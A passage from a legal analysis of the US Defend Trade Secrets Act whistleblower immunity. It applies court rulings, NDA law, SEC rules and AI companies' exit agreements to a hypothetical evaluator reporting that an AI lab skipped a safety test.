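Under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, a whistleblower can file a complaint under seal, and the defendant doesn't receive a copy while the government investigates. The evaluator could use that route only if Lab A had defrauded the government, perhaps by selling it the untested model with a false assurance that the test had been done. A lawsuit needs a legal claim, so the evaluator can't sue merely to put the memo in front of a judge.

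A separate clause covers an individual who reports a suspected violation of law and sues their employer for retaliating. If Lab A dismissed the evaluator for going to a regulator, the evaluator could disclose the relevant secrets to an attorney and use them in the court case. The evaluator would have to file any document containing a secret under seal and could not otherwise disclose the secret without a court order. The clause expressly permits some use of the secret as well as disclosure, but limits that use to the court proceeding.

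The seal does not prevent every leak. If Lab B were a party to the same lawsuit, its lawyers might be entitled to see the filing, and the judge would have to decide who else there could read it. The evaluator's attorney should check who will have access before filing.

### The employer's duty to give notice

Employers must tell employees about the immunity in any contract that governs the use of trade secrets or other confidential information. For this purpose, "employee" includes individual contractors and consultants. The duty applies to contracts signed or updated after 11 May 2016, when the DTSA became law. An employer can also comply by referring in the contract to a policy document that explains how to report suspected violations of law.

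An employer that fails to give notice can still sue, but it cannot recover exemplary damages or attorney's fees under the DTSA from that employee. Exemplary damages are an extra award of up to twice the ordinary damages for wilful and malicious misappropriation. If the evaluator caused $500,000 of harm through such misappropriation, a court could award Lab A up to $1 million more in exemplary damages. Without the notice, Lab A could recover only the $500,000. Troutman's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* describes a 2017 case in which a Michigan federal court applied this rule.

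A missing notice does not make an unprotected disclosure lawful. If the evaluator gave the training details to Lab B and lost the case, the missing notice might only reduce the amount owed. The penalty for omitting the notice also applies only to awards under the DTSA, so an employer might still seek extra damages or fees under state law. The evaluator should reread the NDA for a notice before speaking to anyone, to learn about the immunity and judge the financial risk.

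### Unlawful access

The last paragraph of section 1833(b) is a rule for interpreting the rest. Apart from what it expressly protects, section 1833(b) neither permits other illegal acts nor shields people from liability for them. The paragraph gives one example, "unlawful access of material by unauthorized means".

Levine feared that this paragraph "could swallow the entire rule". An employer might make employees sign an agreement restricting their access to documents, then argue that a whistleblower had broken it. He also asked whether a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, would cancel the immunity.

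The wording allows a narrower reading, which the legislative history supports. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that the provision "immunizes the act of disclosure" but not other unlawful acts, such as unauthorised access. On this reading, if the evaluator guessed a colleague's password to get the memo and then gave the memo to a regulator, Lab A could pursue a claim over the password, but the evaluator would still be immune from a trade secret claim over the disclosure.

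Insiders still face legal risk under this reading. Katyal argues that the immunity would work better if the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act had a matching exception for whistleblowers. The evaluator had permission to read the memo, but copying it to a personal account could still be a separate wrong. The evaluator could instead tell an attorney what the memo contains and ask how an investigator could obtain it from Lab A.

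### Is the list of recipients too short?

Levine and Katyal both welcomed the immunity but thought it did too little. Levine objected that it doesn't cover disclosures to the press or the public. Agencies may not want information about the companies they regulate, or may not act on it, and sometimes only journalists will. Katyal added that insiders can't safely tell academics or watchdog groups either.

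Menell replies that the short list makes a strong immunity possible. Officials and attorneys have duties to protect the secret, so courts can protect the insider without weighing the public benefit against the harm to the owner. A journalist has no such duty to Lab A. If the immunity covered disclosures to the press, courts would probably have to weigh the public interest in each case, and insiders would again be unable to predict the result. Katyal accepts much of this reasoning and praises the use of trusted intermediaries because it allows scrutiny without destroying the secret.

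The reply is a convincing argument for excluding rivals, who can profit from a secret as soon as they learn it. It is less convincing for excluding journalists and safety researchers, who usually don't compete with the owner, although competitors can read what they publish. It also depends on the officials being willing to act, and Menell lists untrustworthy intermediaries among the limitations of his proposal.

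The press has some protection outside the immunity. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in a footnote that the DTSA should not restrict journalists' First Amendment rights. It cited *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), in which the Supreme Court protected the publication of information of public concern that someone else had obtained illegally. That may help a newspaper that publishes the memo, but it doesn't give the same protection to the evaluator who supplied it.

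The short list of permitted recipients matters less when the insider can report the breach without revealing trade secrets. The evaluator may not need the immunity to tell a journalist only that Lab A skipped a test, although the NDA could still forbid it. The limits are most serious when the evidence is itself a trade secret, such as a dangerous-capability score, and no official is interested in it. The evaluator can still show the score to an attorney, but the immunity does not cover either of them disclosing it to the public or to Lab B.

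## How courts have decided immunity claims

Trade secret owners filed more than 9,500 lawsuits under the DTSA in its first ten years, according to Mondaq's *The DTSA Turns Ten*, but very few rulings apply the whistleblower immunity. The seven leading rulings, issued from 2016 to 2021, all come from trial judges, whose decisions other judges don't have to follow. No federal appeals court appears to have interpreted the immunity since 2021.

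In each of the seven cases, the insider filed a motion to dismiss the trade secret claim. When ruling on the motion, the judge must assume that the facts in the owner's complaint are true, and the owner chooses which facts to include. Two insiders won their motions. The other five lost the chance to end the claim before discovery, but could still raise the immunity later.

### The first ruling: Unum v. Loftus

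Timothy Loftus had worked for the insurer Unum since 1985 and was its director of individual disability insurance benefits. In September 2016 Unum's in-house lawyers interviewed him as part of an investigation into how the company handled claims. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *Federal Court Rejects Defend Trade Secrets Act Whistleblower Immunity Defense* (2016), a camera filmed him leaving the office that week with two boxes and a briefcase, and leaving again two days later. He also took a laptop. When Unum asked for everything back, he returned the laptop and kept the documents.

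Loftus's lawyer first told Unum that the documents might be evidence in government inquiries into its business, and that Loftus had secured them so that nobody could destroy them. On 21 October, the lawyer wrote that Loftus had handed them over to get advice about his own position and about whether Unum was complying with a settlement with regulators. Unum sued four days later.

In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), Judge Timothy Hillman of the federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss Unum's trade secret claim against Loftus. He said he had no facts to decide whether the immunity applied. Loftus had not filed any lawsuit that the documents he took could support. Unum's complaint didn't show which documents he had taken, whether his lawyer had all of them, or whether Loftus planned to use them for anything besides investigating a violation of law.

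Hillman also granted Unum an injunction. Loftus and his lawyer had to deliver every Unum document to the court, destroy all copies, and state under oath whether anyone else had received any. Loftus could not give the documents to a third party without the court's permission. If he later needed them to prove his case, he could ask Unum for them in discovery, according to Troutman's *How Safe Is That Harbor?* (2019), an analysis written for employers.

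The court never decided whether Loftus was immune. He and his lawyer filed their sworn statements three weeks after the ruling, and the court's docket shows that the case ended by agreement in February 2017, four months after it began.

### Immunity from suit, or a defence to prove later?

An affirmative defence is a reason why a defendant should win even if everything in the complaint is true. The defendant normally has to raise and prove it, often after months of discovery. An immunity from suit is supposed to spare the defendant the lawsuit itself. Menell criticised Hillman on the CLS Blue Sky Blog for treating the whistleblower immunity as an ordinary defence.

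Menell relied on *Saucier v. Katz* (2001), in which the Supreme Court discussed the immunity that protects government officers from some lawsuits. The Court called it an "immunity from suit" and told judges to decide whether it applies as early as possible. Congress used the word "immunity" both in the heading of the trade secret provision and in the notice that employers must give. Menell thought Hillman should have dismissed the trade secret claims and made Unum pay Loftus's legal fees for bringing them in bad faith.

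Menell also thought the ruling ignored how whistleblowing works. Hillman counted it against Loftus that he had not yet sued, but virtually every whistleblower case begins with an insider taking evidence to a lawyer before anyone has filed anything. Even a whistleblower who has sued under the False Claims Act does so under seal, so the employer's complaint would not mention the suit. The injunction troubled Menell more. Making Loftus reveal who had the documents could alert Unum early to an investigation of the company, and the ban on giving them to third parties presumably included the government.

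The criticism of the injunction is convincing because the order restricted the kind of report that Congress wanted to protect. The criticism of the refusal to dismiss is weaker. The immunity depends on the insider's purpose, which an employer can't know when it has just seen boxes taken from its building. Menell's test starts with the insider's sworn statement, which a judge ordinarily can't consider on a motion to dismiss. The test would fit better at summary judgment, which an insider can request early, although the employer may ask for some discovery first.

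Foley & Lardner suggested that Loftus could instead have filed an answer to the complaint, with his own account of what he did, and then asked for judgment on the pleadings. The judge could have read both documents, though he would still have had to accept Unum's version of any disputed fact.

Later judges agreed with Hillman that the immunity is an affirmative defence. In *FirstEnergy v. Pircio*, one of them still dismissed the case at the start because the companies' own complaint established the defence. Calling the immunity an affirmative defence therefore matters less than Menell feared, but his underlying worry remains, because an insider who wants an early dismissal still depends on what the employer decides to file.

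### Whether it helps to sue first

Wendy Christian was the first insider to win an immunity claim, in *Christian v. Lannett* (2018). Her employer, Lannett, dismissed her in January 2015, and she sued it for sex and disability discrimination. She had kept company documents, and during discovery she produced more than 22,000 pages of them through her attorneys. Lannett then counterclaimed, alleging that she had disclosed trade secrets to her attorneys and her husband.

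The federal court in eastern Pennsylvania dismissed the DTSA claim. The DTSA doesn't apply to conduct that ended before May 2016, which left only the disclosure to her attorneys. She made that disclosure under the court's discovery order, in a lawsuit about violations of federal law. Seyfarth Shaw reports that the court also said Lannett offered no facts suggesting she or her attorneys meant to show the documents to anyone except Lannett.

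Few whistleblowers will have a court order requiring them to hand over the documents, so the decision is a narrow precedent. The timing also helped Christian, because Lannett said she had told her husband in 2013, three years before the DTSA became law. Because he was neither an official nor, as far as the decision shows, her attorney, the claim might have survived if the same conversation had taken place in 2017.

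*1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018) had the opposite outcome. The company suspected that an employee, Bodor, was overstating her hours. When she learned that it was investigating her, she forwarded dozens of confidential documents to her personal email account, deleted information from her work account and photographed other material with her phone. She said she took the documents to report the company to California's licensing board for contractors. The judge refused to dismiss the company's claim because sending information to a government agency was not enough on its own for immunity, and the complaint did not show what she had told the board or whether she had told it "in confidence".

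Based on the early decisions, *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers*, published by IPWatchdog in January 2020, advised employers to "be first to court." In the four cases it covered, only one employee established the immunity at the outset, and she had sued before her employer did. Unum and 1-800 Remodel wrote complaints that left out the facts the employees needed, and the judges had to accept those complaints as true. In *Christian*, the judge could look at the employee's own lawsuit to see why her attorneys had the documents.

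Four months later, another case in the same Pennsylvania court showed that suing first does not by itself establish immunity. William Garcia worked for Vertical Screen, which screens job applicants. A week before the company dismissed him, he emailed company documents to his personal account. He sued the company over unpaid overtime and, separately, over discrimination. In the discrimination case, the company brought trade secret claims against him, and Garcia replied that he had given the documents to his attorneys to pursue the overtime violations.

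In *Garcia v. Vertical Screen, Inc.* (2020), Judge Eduardo Robreno held that it was too early to decide whether Garcia was immune. The company's claims did not show whether Garcia had given his attorneys all the documents, what was in them, or whether he had another use for them. Robreno took this list from *Unum*. He also thought the email was consistent with theft, or at least with a breach of Garcia's confidentiality agreement. The parties were still litigating almost two years later, when the court issued another opinion, *Garcia v. Vertical Screen* (2022).

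### Documents that go further than the report

Christopher Young had a stronger record of whistleblowing than Loftus or Garcia, but he also failed to get the lawsuit against him dismissed early. He worked for Argos, a ready-mix concrete seller, which alleged that he secretly printed documents, photographed emails and recorded private conversations. In 2013 he filed a whistleblower lawsuit on the government's behalf, accusing Argos of fixing prices. Federal and state authorities investigated but declined to take the case over, and in 2016 his attorney moved to drop it. Argos fired him around that time, and he went to work for a competitor, Southeast Ready Mix. Two years later, Argos sued Young and Southeast.

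In *Argos v. Young* (2019), Young argued that he had copied Argos's documents for his attorney, who then used them to bring a lawsuit. A federal judge in Georgia refused to dismiss Argos's claim because the company alleged that much of what Young took had nothing to do with price fixing. If so, he might not have disclosed those documents solely to report a violation.

Berman Fink Van Horn's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update* (2020) considers the ruling sound but warns that if an employer can defeat the immunity merely by alleging that some documents were irrelevant, insiders lose the protection from retaliatory lawsuits that Congress intended to give them. It also suggests that Argos wasn't very worried about its secrets, because the company waited several years after Young's lawsuit became public before suing. The risk is greatest for insiders who take whole folders, because the employer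 will almost always find something irrelevant in them. An evaluator who gives an attorney only the memo page about the skipped test leaves Lab A with much less to call irrelevant.

*Sorensen v. Polukoff* differed because the insider allegedly used the material for a second purpose. Sherman Sorensen, a Utah cardiologist, hired another cardiologist, Gerald Polukoff, in 2011. According to Sorensen, Polukoff misled the practice's computer contractor and obtained a hard drive with information on about 10,000 patients. When Sorensen later asked about a missing drive, Polukoff denied knowing anything. In December 2012 Polukoff sued on the government's behalf, alleging that Sorensen had performed unnecessary heart procedures and billed the government for them. Polukoff and his attorneys admitted using the drive in that case, and the Justice Department also received it.

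Sorensen said they also used the patient information to recruit his former patients to sue him for malpractice. In *Sorensen v. Polukoff*, decided in April 2020, Judge Ted Stewart wrote that the immunity "may immunize" the disclosures to the Justice Department and to attorneys. But he thought nobody could seriously argue that everything alleged in the complaint was done solely to report a violation, so he let the federal trade secret claim continue. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Utah, had considered the case in 2019, but only on a racketeering claim.

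Stewart did not decide that the disclosure to the Justice Department was protected, although the later opinion in *Pircio* describes his ruling that way. He also referred to "Defendants" without considering whether the two law firms among them could count as "an individual". His ruling therefore only weakly supports the idea that organisations can claim the immunity.

His distinction between reporting and other uses nevertheless follows from the statute's wording, because its main clause covers only disclosure. Suppose the evaluator gives Lab A's unreleased test scores to a state attorney general, then joins Lab B and uses the same scores to decide which training methods to try. The immunity can cover the report to the attorney general but not the work at Lab B, even if the report was genuine.

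### FirstEnergy v. Pircio

The most detailed ruling on the immunity arose from a political scandal in Ohio. In the summer of 2020, federal prosecutors charged the speaker of the state's House of Representatives, Larry Householder, in a case that implicated a former subsidiary of the energy company FirstEnergy. Michael Pircio tested the controls on FirstEnergy's computer systems for Clearsulting, a consulting firm that helped the company comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the corporate fraud law.

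Clearsulting dismissed Pircio on 30 July 2020. The companies alleged that he then entered a password-protected workspace and downloaded 57 FirstEnergy files, some of which were unrelated to his work or predated his employment. On 20 August, Clearsulting emailed him to demand that he delete whatever he had taken. His attorney replied the next day that Pircio had given the documents to him, that he, the attorney, had given them to a government agency (the Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC), and that Pircio had shared nothing with anyone else.

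Clearsulting and FirstEnergy sued and attached this letter to their complaint. Attaching it probably lost them the federal trade secret claim. In *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), Judge J. Philip Calabrese noted that the letter followed the language of the immunity. It identified the recipients and said there were no others, and the complaint alleged nothing to the contrary. An affirmative defence rarely succeeds on a motion to dismiss, but here the companies' own complaint included the proof. Calabrese dismissed the trade secret claims under both federal and Ohio law.

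#### Mixed motives

The companies argued that discovery might show that Pircio had not acted "solely" to report wrongdoing. Calabrese called this speculation. At the hearing, the companies also suggested that Pircio's motives were impure. Calabrese replied that this made no difference because the complaint alleged no disclosure beyond those the statute allows.

The most helpful part of the decision for insiders is its approach to purpose. Under Calabrese's approach, the best evidence of purpose is where the information went, so an angry former employee who tells only an attorney can still qualify for immunity. He distinguished *Unum*, *Bodor* and *Garcia* because the judges in those cases could not tell from the complaint where all the documents had gone or what the employees had done with them. But he did not say that motive could never matter. An email in which the insider offered the same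 files to a competitor would give the employer much more than speculation.

#### Improper acquisition

The companies next argued that the immunity covers disclosing a trade secret but not acquiring one. They said that even if Pircio could lawfully give the files to his attorney, he had no right to download them. Calabrese admitted that the argument had "some superficial appeal" but rejected it.

He reasoned that acquiring a trade secret is misappropriation only if someone uses "improper means", and that the statutory definition of improper means does not mention exceeding one's authorised access. The companies had not alleged theft, and they could not rely on a breach of the duty of secrecy because the statute protected the only disclosures in the complaint. He thought any other reading could lead to the nonsensical result that a whistleblower was immune for handing over a document but liable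 for having obtained it.

His practical point is stronger than his reading of the definition. The definition says that "improper means" includes theft, bribery and the other listed examples, and lawyers usually read "includes" as introducing an incomplete list. In *Soto*, Judge Woods let an acquisition claim proceed against an employee who had uploaded files in breach of company policy, and Robreno thought Garcia's email to himself could support such a claim. Another court could distinguish between information an insider learned at work and files a former employee went back to collect. An evaluator therefore can't safely rely on *Pircio* as permission to download Lab A's files.

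Calabrese also considered the last paragraph of the immunity provision, which mentions "unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". He read it as leaving other laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in force without narrowing the immunity from trade secret claims. This is only one court's reading, but it partly answers Levine's fear that the paragraph would defeat the immunity.

#### Computer access and contract

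Pircio did not argue that the immunity protected him from the claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He won on that claim because the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio, reads the Act as a law against hacking that does not cover employees who misuse information they can already open. Clearsulting conceded that Pircio was not a hacker. In a later dispute between an employer and two former employees, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the employees' breaches of workplace policy were not federal crimes under the Act. In *Bodor*, by contrast, the computer claim had survived along with the trade secret claim, and Troutman notes that the judge questioned whether the immunity could apply to the computer claim.

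The contract ruling could matter more to people who have signed NDAs. Pircio's employment agreement broadly forbade him to disclose confidential information, but it also incorporated the federal immunity. Clearsulting argued that its claim concerned the downloads, not what he had told officials. Calabrese held that Clearsulting could sue for breach of contract only over conduct that the immunity and the computer statute did not cover, and he left open whether there was any.

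The immunity's wording refers only to liability under trade secret law, so this result depends on Pircio's contract. An employer that writes the immunity into an NDA to satisfy the notice requirement may also limit its contract claims. It's less clear what would happen if the NDA only pointed to a separate whistleblowing policy, or didn't mention the immunity at all.

With the federal claims gone, Calabrese declined to decide the remaining state claims and dismissed them without prejudice, which allows the parties to bring them again elsewhere. They included what was left of the contract claim, a claim under an Ohio law against accessing a network beyond one's authority, and Pircio's claims that Clearsulting had fired him unlawfully.

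### Which facts win early

The documents before the judge explain the results better than who sued first does. Christian and Garcia both sued before their employers did, but only Christian won. Pircio won even though the companies sued him.

| Case | What the judge could tell about the disclosure | Did the immunity end the DTSA claim early? |
|---|---|---|
| *Unum v. Loftus* (2016) | Loftus said his attorney had the documents, but nobody had identified them or filed a lawsuit | No |
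| *Christian v. Lannett* (2018) | Her attorneys received the documents in a discrimination case, under a discovery order | Yes |
| *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018) | She complained to a state agency, but the content and confidentiality of the complaint were unclear | No |
| *Argos v. Young* (2019) | His attorney received documents for a price-fixing case, but many were allegedly irrelevant | No |
| *Sorensen v. Polukoff* (2020) | Attorneys and the Justice Department received the drive, but Polukoff and his attorneys allegedly also used it to recruit patients for lawsuits | No |
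| *Garcia v. Vertical Screen* (2020) | He said he gave the documents to his attorneys, but the company's claims didn't show it | No |
| *FirstEnergy v. Pircio* (2021) | A letter attached to the complaint said that only his attorney and government officials had the files | Yes |

In both cases where the immunity claim succeeded, the judge knew where the documents had gone and could connect them to a suspected violation of law, and no one alleged another recipient or use that the DTSA covered. This pattern comes from only two cases, too few to establish a rule, and one of them, *Christian*, involved an unusual discovery order.

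A written record is the part an insider can control. Loftus's attorney also wrote letters, but they did not say clearly that nobody else had the documents. The evaluator's attorney could write to Lab A:

> My client gave me one page of the memo in confidence. I have given it, in confidence, to a state attorney general, solely to report a suspected violation of the FTC Act. My client has not shared it, or the information in it, with anyone else.

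After *Pircio*, a careful employer will leave a letter like this out of its complaint, but the evaluator may still be able to use it. Calabrese noted that a judge can consider a document attached to the defendant's motion to dismiss if the complaint refers to it and it is central to the claims. Otherwise, the evaluator can attach the letter to an answer or use it at summary judgment.

### Telling an attorney and a friend at Lab B

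Suppose the evaluator gives the memo page to an attorney on Monday and asks whether skipping the test deceived customers. On Tuesday the evaluator phones a friend at Lab B. The friend doubts the story, so the evaluator reads out the scores of Lab A's unreleased models to prove it.

The immunity should still cover the first of these two disclosures, but the call to Lab B has no protection. *Sorensen* and *Pircio* both support separating a protected report from whatever else the insider did with the information.

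The call also weakens the evaluator's position on the first disclosure. Pircio's motives didn't matter because the companies could not identify any recipient outside the statute's list. Lab A could identify one, and it would argue that the evaluator was collecting information for a competitor and went to the attorney for cover. That argument would look stronger if the evaluator later took a job at Lab B, as Young did with a competitor of Argos. A judge might well reject it on the evidence, but only after discovery. In *Sorensen*, the trade secret claim went forward even though some of the disclosures might have been immune.

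The evaluator would be safer if the call had revealed only that Lab A skipped the test, which probably isn't a trade secret. But Lab A may not know what was said. It could allege that the evaluator also passed on technical information, and if the allegation was plausible, the judge would have to accept it for the time being. Lab A could then demand the evaluator's messages to the friend, which aren't confidential the way messages to an attorney normally are.

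The evaluator's attorney could no longer truthfully write the letter's last sentence. If the attorney wrote it without knowing about the call, Lab A could use the friend's messages to show it was false, and the record meant to prove an honest purpose would become evidence against it. The evaluator should tell the attorney about the friend before the attorney writes to anyone.

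## Claims the immunity does not stop

The immunity covers only liability under "trade secret law", so an employer can sue over the same documents on other grounds. BofI Federal Bank did so after Charles Erhart, an internal auditor in San Diego, reported it to two federal regulators in 2015. The bank sued for breach of contract, disloyalty, conversion (wrongfully taking control of someone else's property) and unlawful computer access, among other claims, but not under trade secret law. Erhart acted before the immunity existed and had to rely on other defences, which insiders still need against claims of this kind.

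### Breach of a nondisclosure agreement

Erhart had promised not to use or disclose the bank's confidential information "in any manner whatsoever", with no exception for regulators. He argued that enforcing the promise would violate public policy. Under the test California courts use, a judge can refuse to enforce a contract term if a public policy against enforcing it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it.

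In *Erhart v. BofI* (2017), Judge Cynthia Bashant of the federal court in San Diego accepted that the bank had strong reasons to enforce the agreement, including protecting its trade secrets and its customers' privacy. For each of Erhart's actions, she weighed those reasons against the state and federal laws that protect whistleblowers.

The judge held that the bank could not enforce the agreement against the whistleblower's reports to regulators. Leaks to the press would not be protected, because none of the statutes he cited covers them. She relied on *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), in which the Ninth Circuit refused to protect two employees who had talked to a newspaper. They had argued that a newspaper story might eventually bring the information to regulators. *Tides* concerned a different statute from the federal immunity, but Lab A could cite it against a broad reading of "indirectly" in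 the immunity.

Erhart had also emailed his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' Social Security numbers. He said he wanted her to keep it safe because he feared the bank would destroy evidence. Bashant thought a jury could excuse this if the information was relevant, his fear was reasonable and he meant to support his report. She noted that his mother had nothing to gain from the spreadsheet. In an earlier case, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit did not protect an employee who had taken a list ranking staff for layoffs from his supervisor's desk and shown it to a colleague who was due to lose his job. A friend at Lab B is more like that colleague than like Erhart's mother, because the friend's employer could benefit.

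A contract claim can also fail because the NDA itself incorporates the federal immunity, as Pircio's did. Otherwise, the evaluator's best defence to a contract claim is a statute that protects the particular report. That defence fits a report to a state attorney general about suspected deception well, but not a call to Lab B.

### SEC Rule 21F-17

Rule 21F-17(a) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement. Bashant held that the bank would break this rule if it enforced the agreement over Erhart's reports to the SEC.

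The SEC can also act before an employer threatens anyone. Its first case under the rule, in 2015, was against the engineering company KBR, which paid $130,000 over the wording of a confidentiality statement, although the SEC knew of no employee whom the wording had silenced. Penalties have since grown. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over agreements that restricted what clients could tell the SEC. In September 2024, seven companies agreed to pay more than $3 million in total.

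The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards.

The rule protects only communications with the SEC, and only about possible securities violations. Skipping a safety test isn't a securities violation in itself, but telling investors that the test took place might be. If Lab A did that, the evaluator could report it to the SEC despite the NDA, but the rule would not protect the same report to Lab B.

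### OpenAI's exit agreements

Exit agreements can be harder to refuse than ordinary NDAs, because the company can withhold money from employees who don't sign. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. OpenAI then dropped the requirement and released former employees from the promise, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

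In a complaint to the SEC that July, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower awards. If so, the agreements would raise the same problem as Monolith's. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. Senator Grassley, who had co-sponsored the trade secret immunity, wrote to Altman about the agreements.

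Some of the largest developers have since changed their policies. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns about it. Companies can change these policies, but California's SB 53 now prohibits frontier developers from using contracts to prevent certain safety reports.

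Complaints continued after these changes. The year after Grassley's letter, his office said that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive NDAs and severance agreements was still discouraging reports to the government. The office was promoting his AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which 22 groups had endorsed. The groups pointed out that insiders' warnings often concern conduct that is dangerous but not yet illegal. Neither the immunity nor Rule 21F-17 covers warnings about such conduct.

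Freedom to criticise a company does not include freedom to reveal its secrets. A former OpenAI employee whom the company has released from a promise not to criticise it can call its testing careless, but still has a duty to protect its training methods.

### California's exception for trade secrets

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, was one of the statutes behind Bashant's ruling. It forbids employers to retaliate against employees who report suspected violations of law to a government agency or to someone with authority over them. But subdivision (g) excludes employers' rules that protect trade secrets and their actions against employees who break those rules.

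The exception removes a protection without creating a new liability, so the federal immunity still protects a qualifying report from a trade secret claim. But the immunity doesn't prevent Lab A from dismissing the evaluator. If the evaluator sued over the dismissal under section 1102.5, Lab A could argue that it was only enforcing its trade secret rules.

The immunity's wording concerns liability, not employment, though the evaluator could reasonably argue that an employer should not be able to punish a disclosure that federal law deliberately protects. *Erhart* doesn't settle the question. Bashant thought the bank's strategic plan was probably a trade secret, but her 2017 order did not discuss subdivision (g). The simplest way to avoid the exception is to report the skipped test without disclosing any trade secrets.

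### Disloyalty and conversion

Employees owe their employer a duty of loyalty even if they have signed nothing. In *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2020), Bashant listed three parts of the duty under California law:

- not competing with the employer or helping its competitors;
- not using the job to obtain a benefit from someone else; and
- not using or passing on the employer's confidential information for the employee's own purposes or a third party's.

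Junior employees owe this duty too. BofI had no evidence that Erhart had helped a competitor or received a benefit, so only the third part could go to a jury. The jury could still find that a whistleblower statute protected what he did.

If the evaluator calls Lab B while still working for Lab A, Lab A will have the evidence that BofI lacked. Even if the evaluator reveals only that Lab A skipped the test, which probably isn't a trade secret, the call could breach the duty of loyalty, because that duty covers whom an employee helps as well as what the employee reveals.

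Conversion is a weaker claim in California, because the state's trade secret act displaces most other tort claims over business information. BofI argued that its information gave it no trade advantage and so fell outside the act. Bashant ruled that the act displaces claims over confidential business information even when the information doesn't qualify as a trade secret, since otherwise an employer could win by proving less. BofI could continue only with its claims over customers' and employees' personal data, which it had a duty to protect, and over physical items such as keys and an access card.

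If Lab A sued in California over the memo, it would therefore have to rely mainly on contract or trade secret law. The evaluator could raise the immunity against a trade secret claim. Courts in some other states displace fewer claims. Returning the documents can reduce the damages for conversion, but it doesn't defeat the claim.

### Unlawful computer access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who exceed their authorised access to a computer as well as those who have none. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because a bad reason for opening a permitted file isn't enough. A person must obtain information from parts of the computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders.

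An evaluator who opens the memo in a folder they can use for work therefore has a good defence, even if company policy forbids copying the memo. But the Court did not decide whether a contract or policy is enough to put a folder off limits, or if that takes a technical barrier such as a password.

*Van Buren* doesn't help someone whose access has ended. *Purloined Letters*, a survey for employers by Ellis, Jones and other lawyers at Littler Mendelson, describes a man who, after losing his job, used his old login to collect evidence for a discrimination complaint. He was arrested, and a judge ordered him to return the documents. He later obtained many of them through discovery.

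Deleting files can also expose a whistleblower to liability. While on medical leave, Erhart deleted about 3,100 files and folders from his work laptop before returning it. He testified that he wanted to make it harder for the bank to identify his investigations. The bank had already suspended his remote access and asked for the laptop back, so Bashant left it to a jury to decide whether he still had permission to use it. A federal claim for unauthorized computer use requires a loss of at least $5,000, but the cost of a forensic investigation can count towards it.

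California's computer crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code, goes further and can apply to someone who had permission to use the computer but knowingly took or deleted data without permission. It exempts acts reasonably necessary to the person's work. Reading the memo as part of the evaluator's job should qualify, but copying it for a report might not.

### Telling someone outside government

The public interest privilege that state courts recognised before the immunity may protect some disclosures to people outside government. It is described in comment c to section 40 of the *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of American law are influential. The Institute's *Restatement (First) of Torts* (1939) already imposed liability only on people who disclosed a secret "without a privilege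 to do so".

According to comment c, courts are likely to recognise the privilege when the information is relevant to public health or safety, to a crime or tort, or to another matter of substantial public concern. Unlike the federal immunity, the privilege has no list of permitted recipients and doesn't require a suspected violation of law. It could therefore help an evaluator who gives a dangerous-capability score to an independent safety organisation.

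The privilege is much less likely to protect a disclosure to Lab B. It is for disclosures that serve a purpose other than commercial exploitation, and a rival can exploit a secret whatever the insider intended. The Institute also considers it improper acquisition to knowingly accept a secret from someone who is breaching a confidence, so Lab B could be liable too.

Section 40 does not govern claims for breach of contract or disloyalty. Courts do not have to follow the Institute's summaries, and the Institute noted that there was little case law on injunctions against privileged disclosures. It is also uncertain whether the privilege applies to claims under the DTSA, which Congress passed two decades later.

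Agency law, which governs people (agents) who act on behalf of someone else (the principal), provides a better argument for telling a private company. The Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) allows an agent to tell the authorities about the principal's crime, and to tell a private party whom the principal's illegal conduct is harming or will harm.

*Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972) is a rare example. A surveying company that had promised to keep its results confidential found that its client's oil well ran under neighbouring land, and told the neighbours. The client sued for breach of contract and lost, because the Tenth Circuit would not enforce a promise to conceal what looked like theft.

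Lab B could be in a similar position if Lab A beat it to a contract by falsely telling the customer that it had run the safety test. The evaluator could then argue that Lab B was a victim of the deception, but that would justify revealing the false statement, not Lab A's training methods. If Lab A had only broken a voluntary promise, Lab B might not be a victim of anything illegal.

Another California case, *Cariveau v. Halferty* (2000), also protected a report to a private company. An investor had settled a dispute with a securities agent and promised to keep the agent's misconduct secret. She then wrote to the agent's employer, which dismissed him. The court refused to enforce the promise. As Bashant explained, securities industry rules relied on employers to supervise their agents. Lab B has no comparable authority over Lab A.

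Neither *Lachman* nor *Cariveau* was about giving a trade secret to a competitor, and no court appears to have used either the privilege or agency law to protect such a disclosure.

### How courts judge the taking of documents

An insider may be entitled to make a report and still be liable for taking documents to support it. The two leading examples are Erhart and Mary Cafasso. Cafasso suspected her employer, a General Dynamics company, of hiding new inventions from the government. She lost to the company in the Ninth Circuit in *US ex rel Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011).

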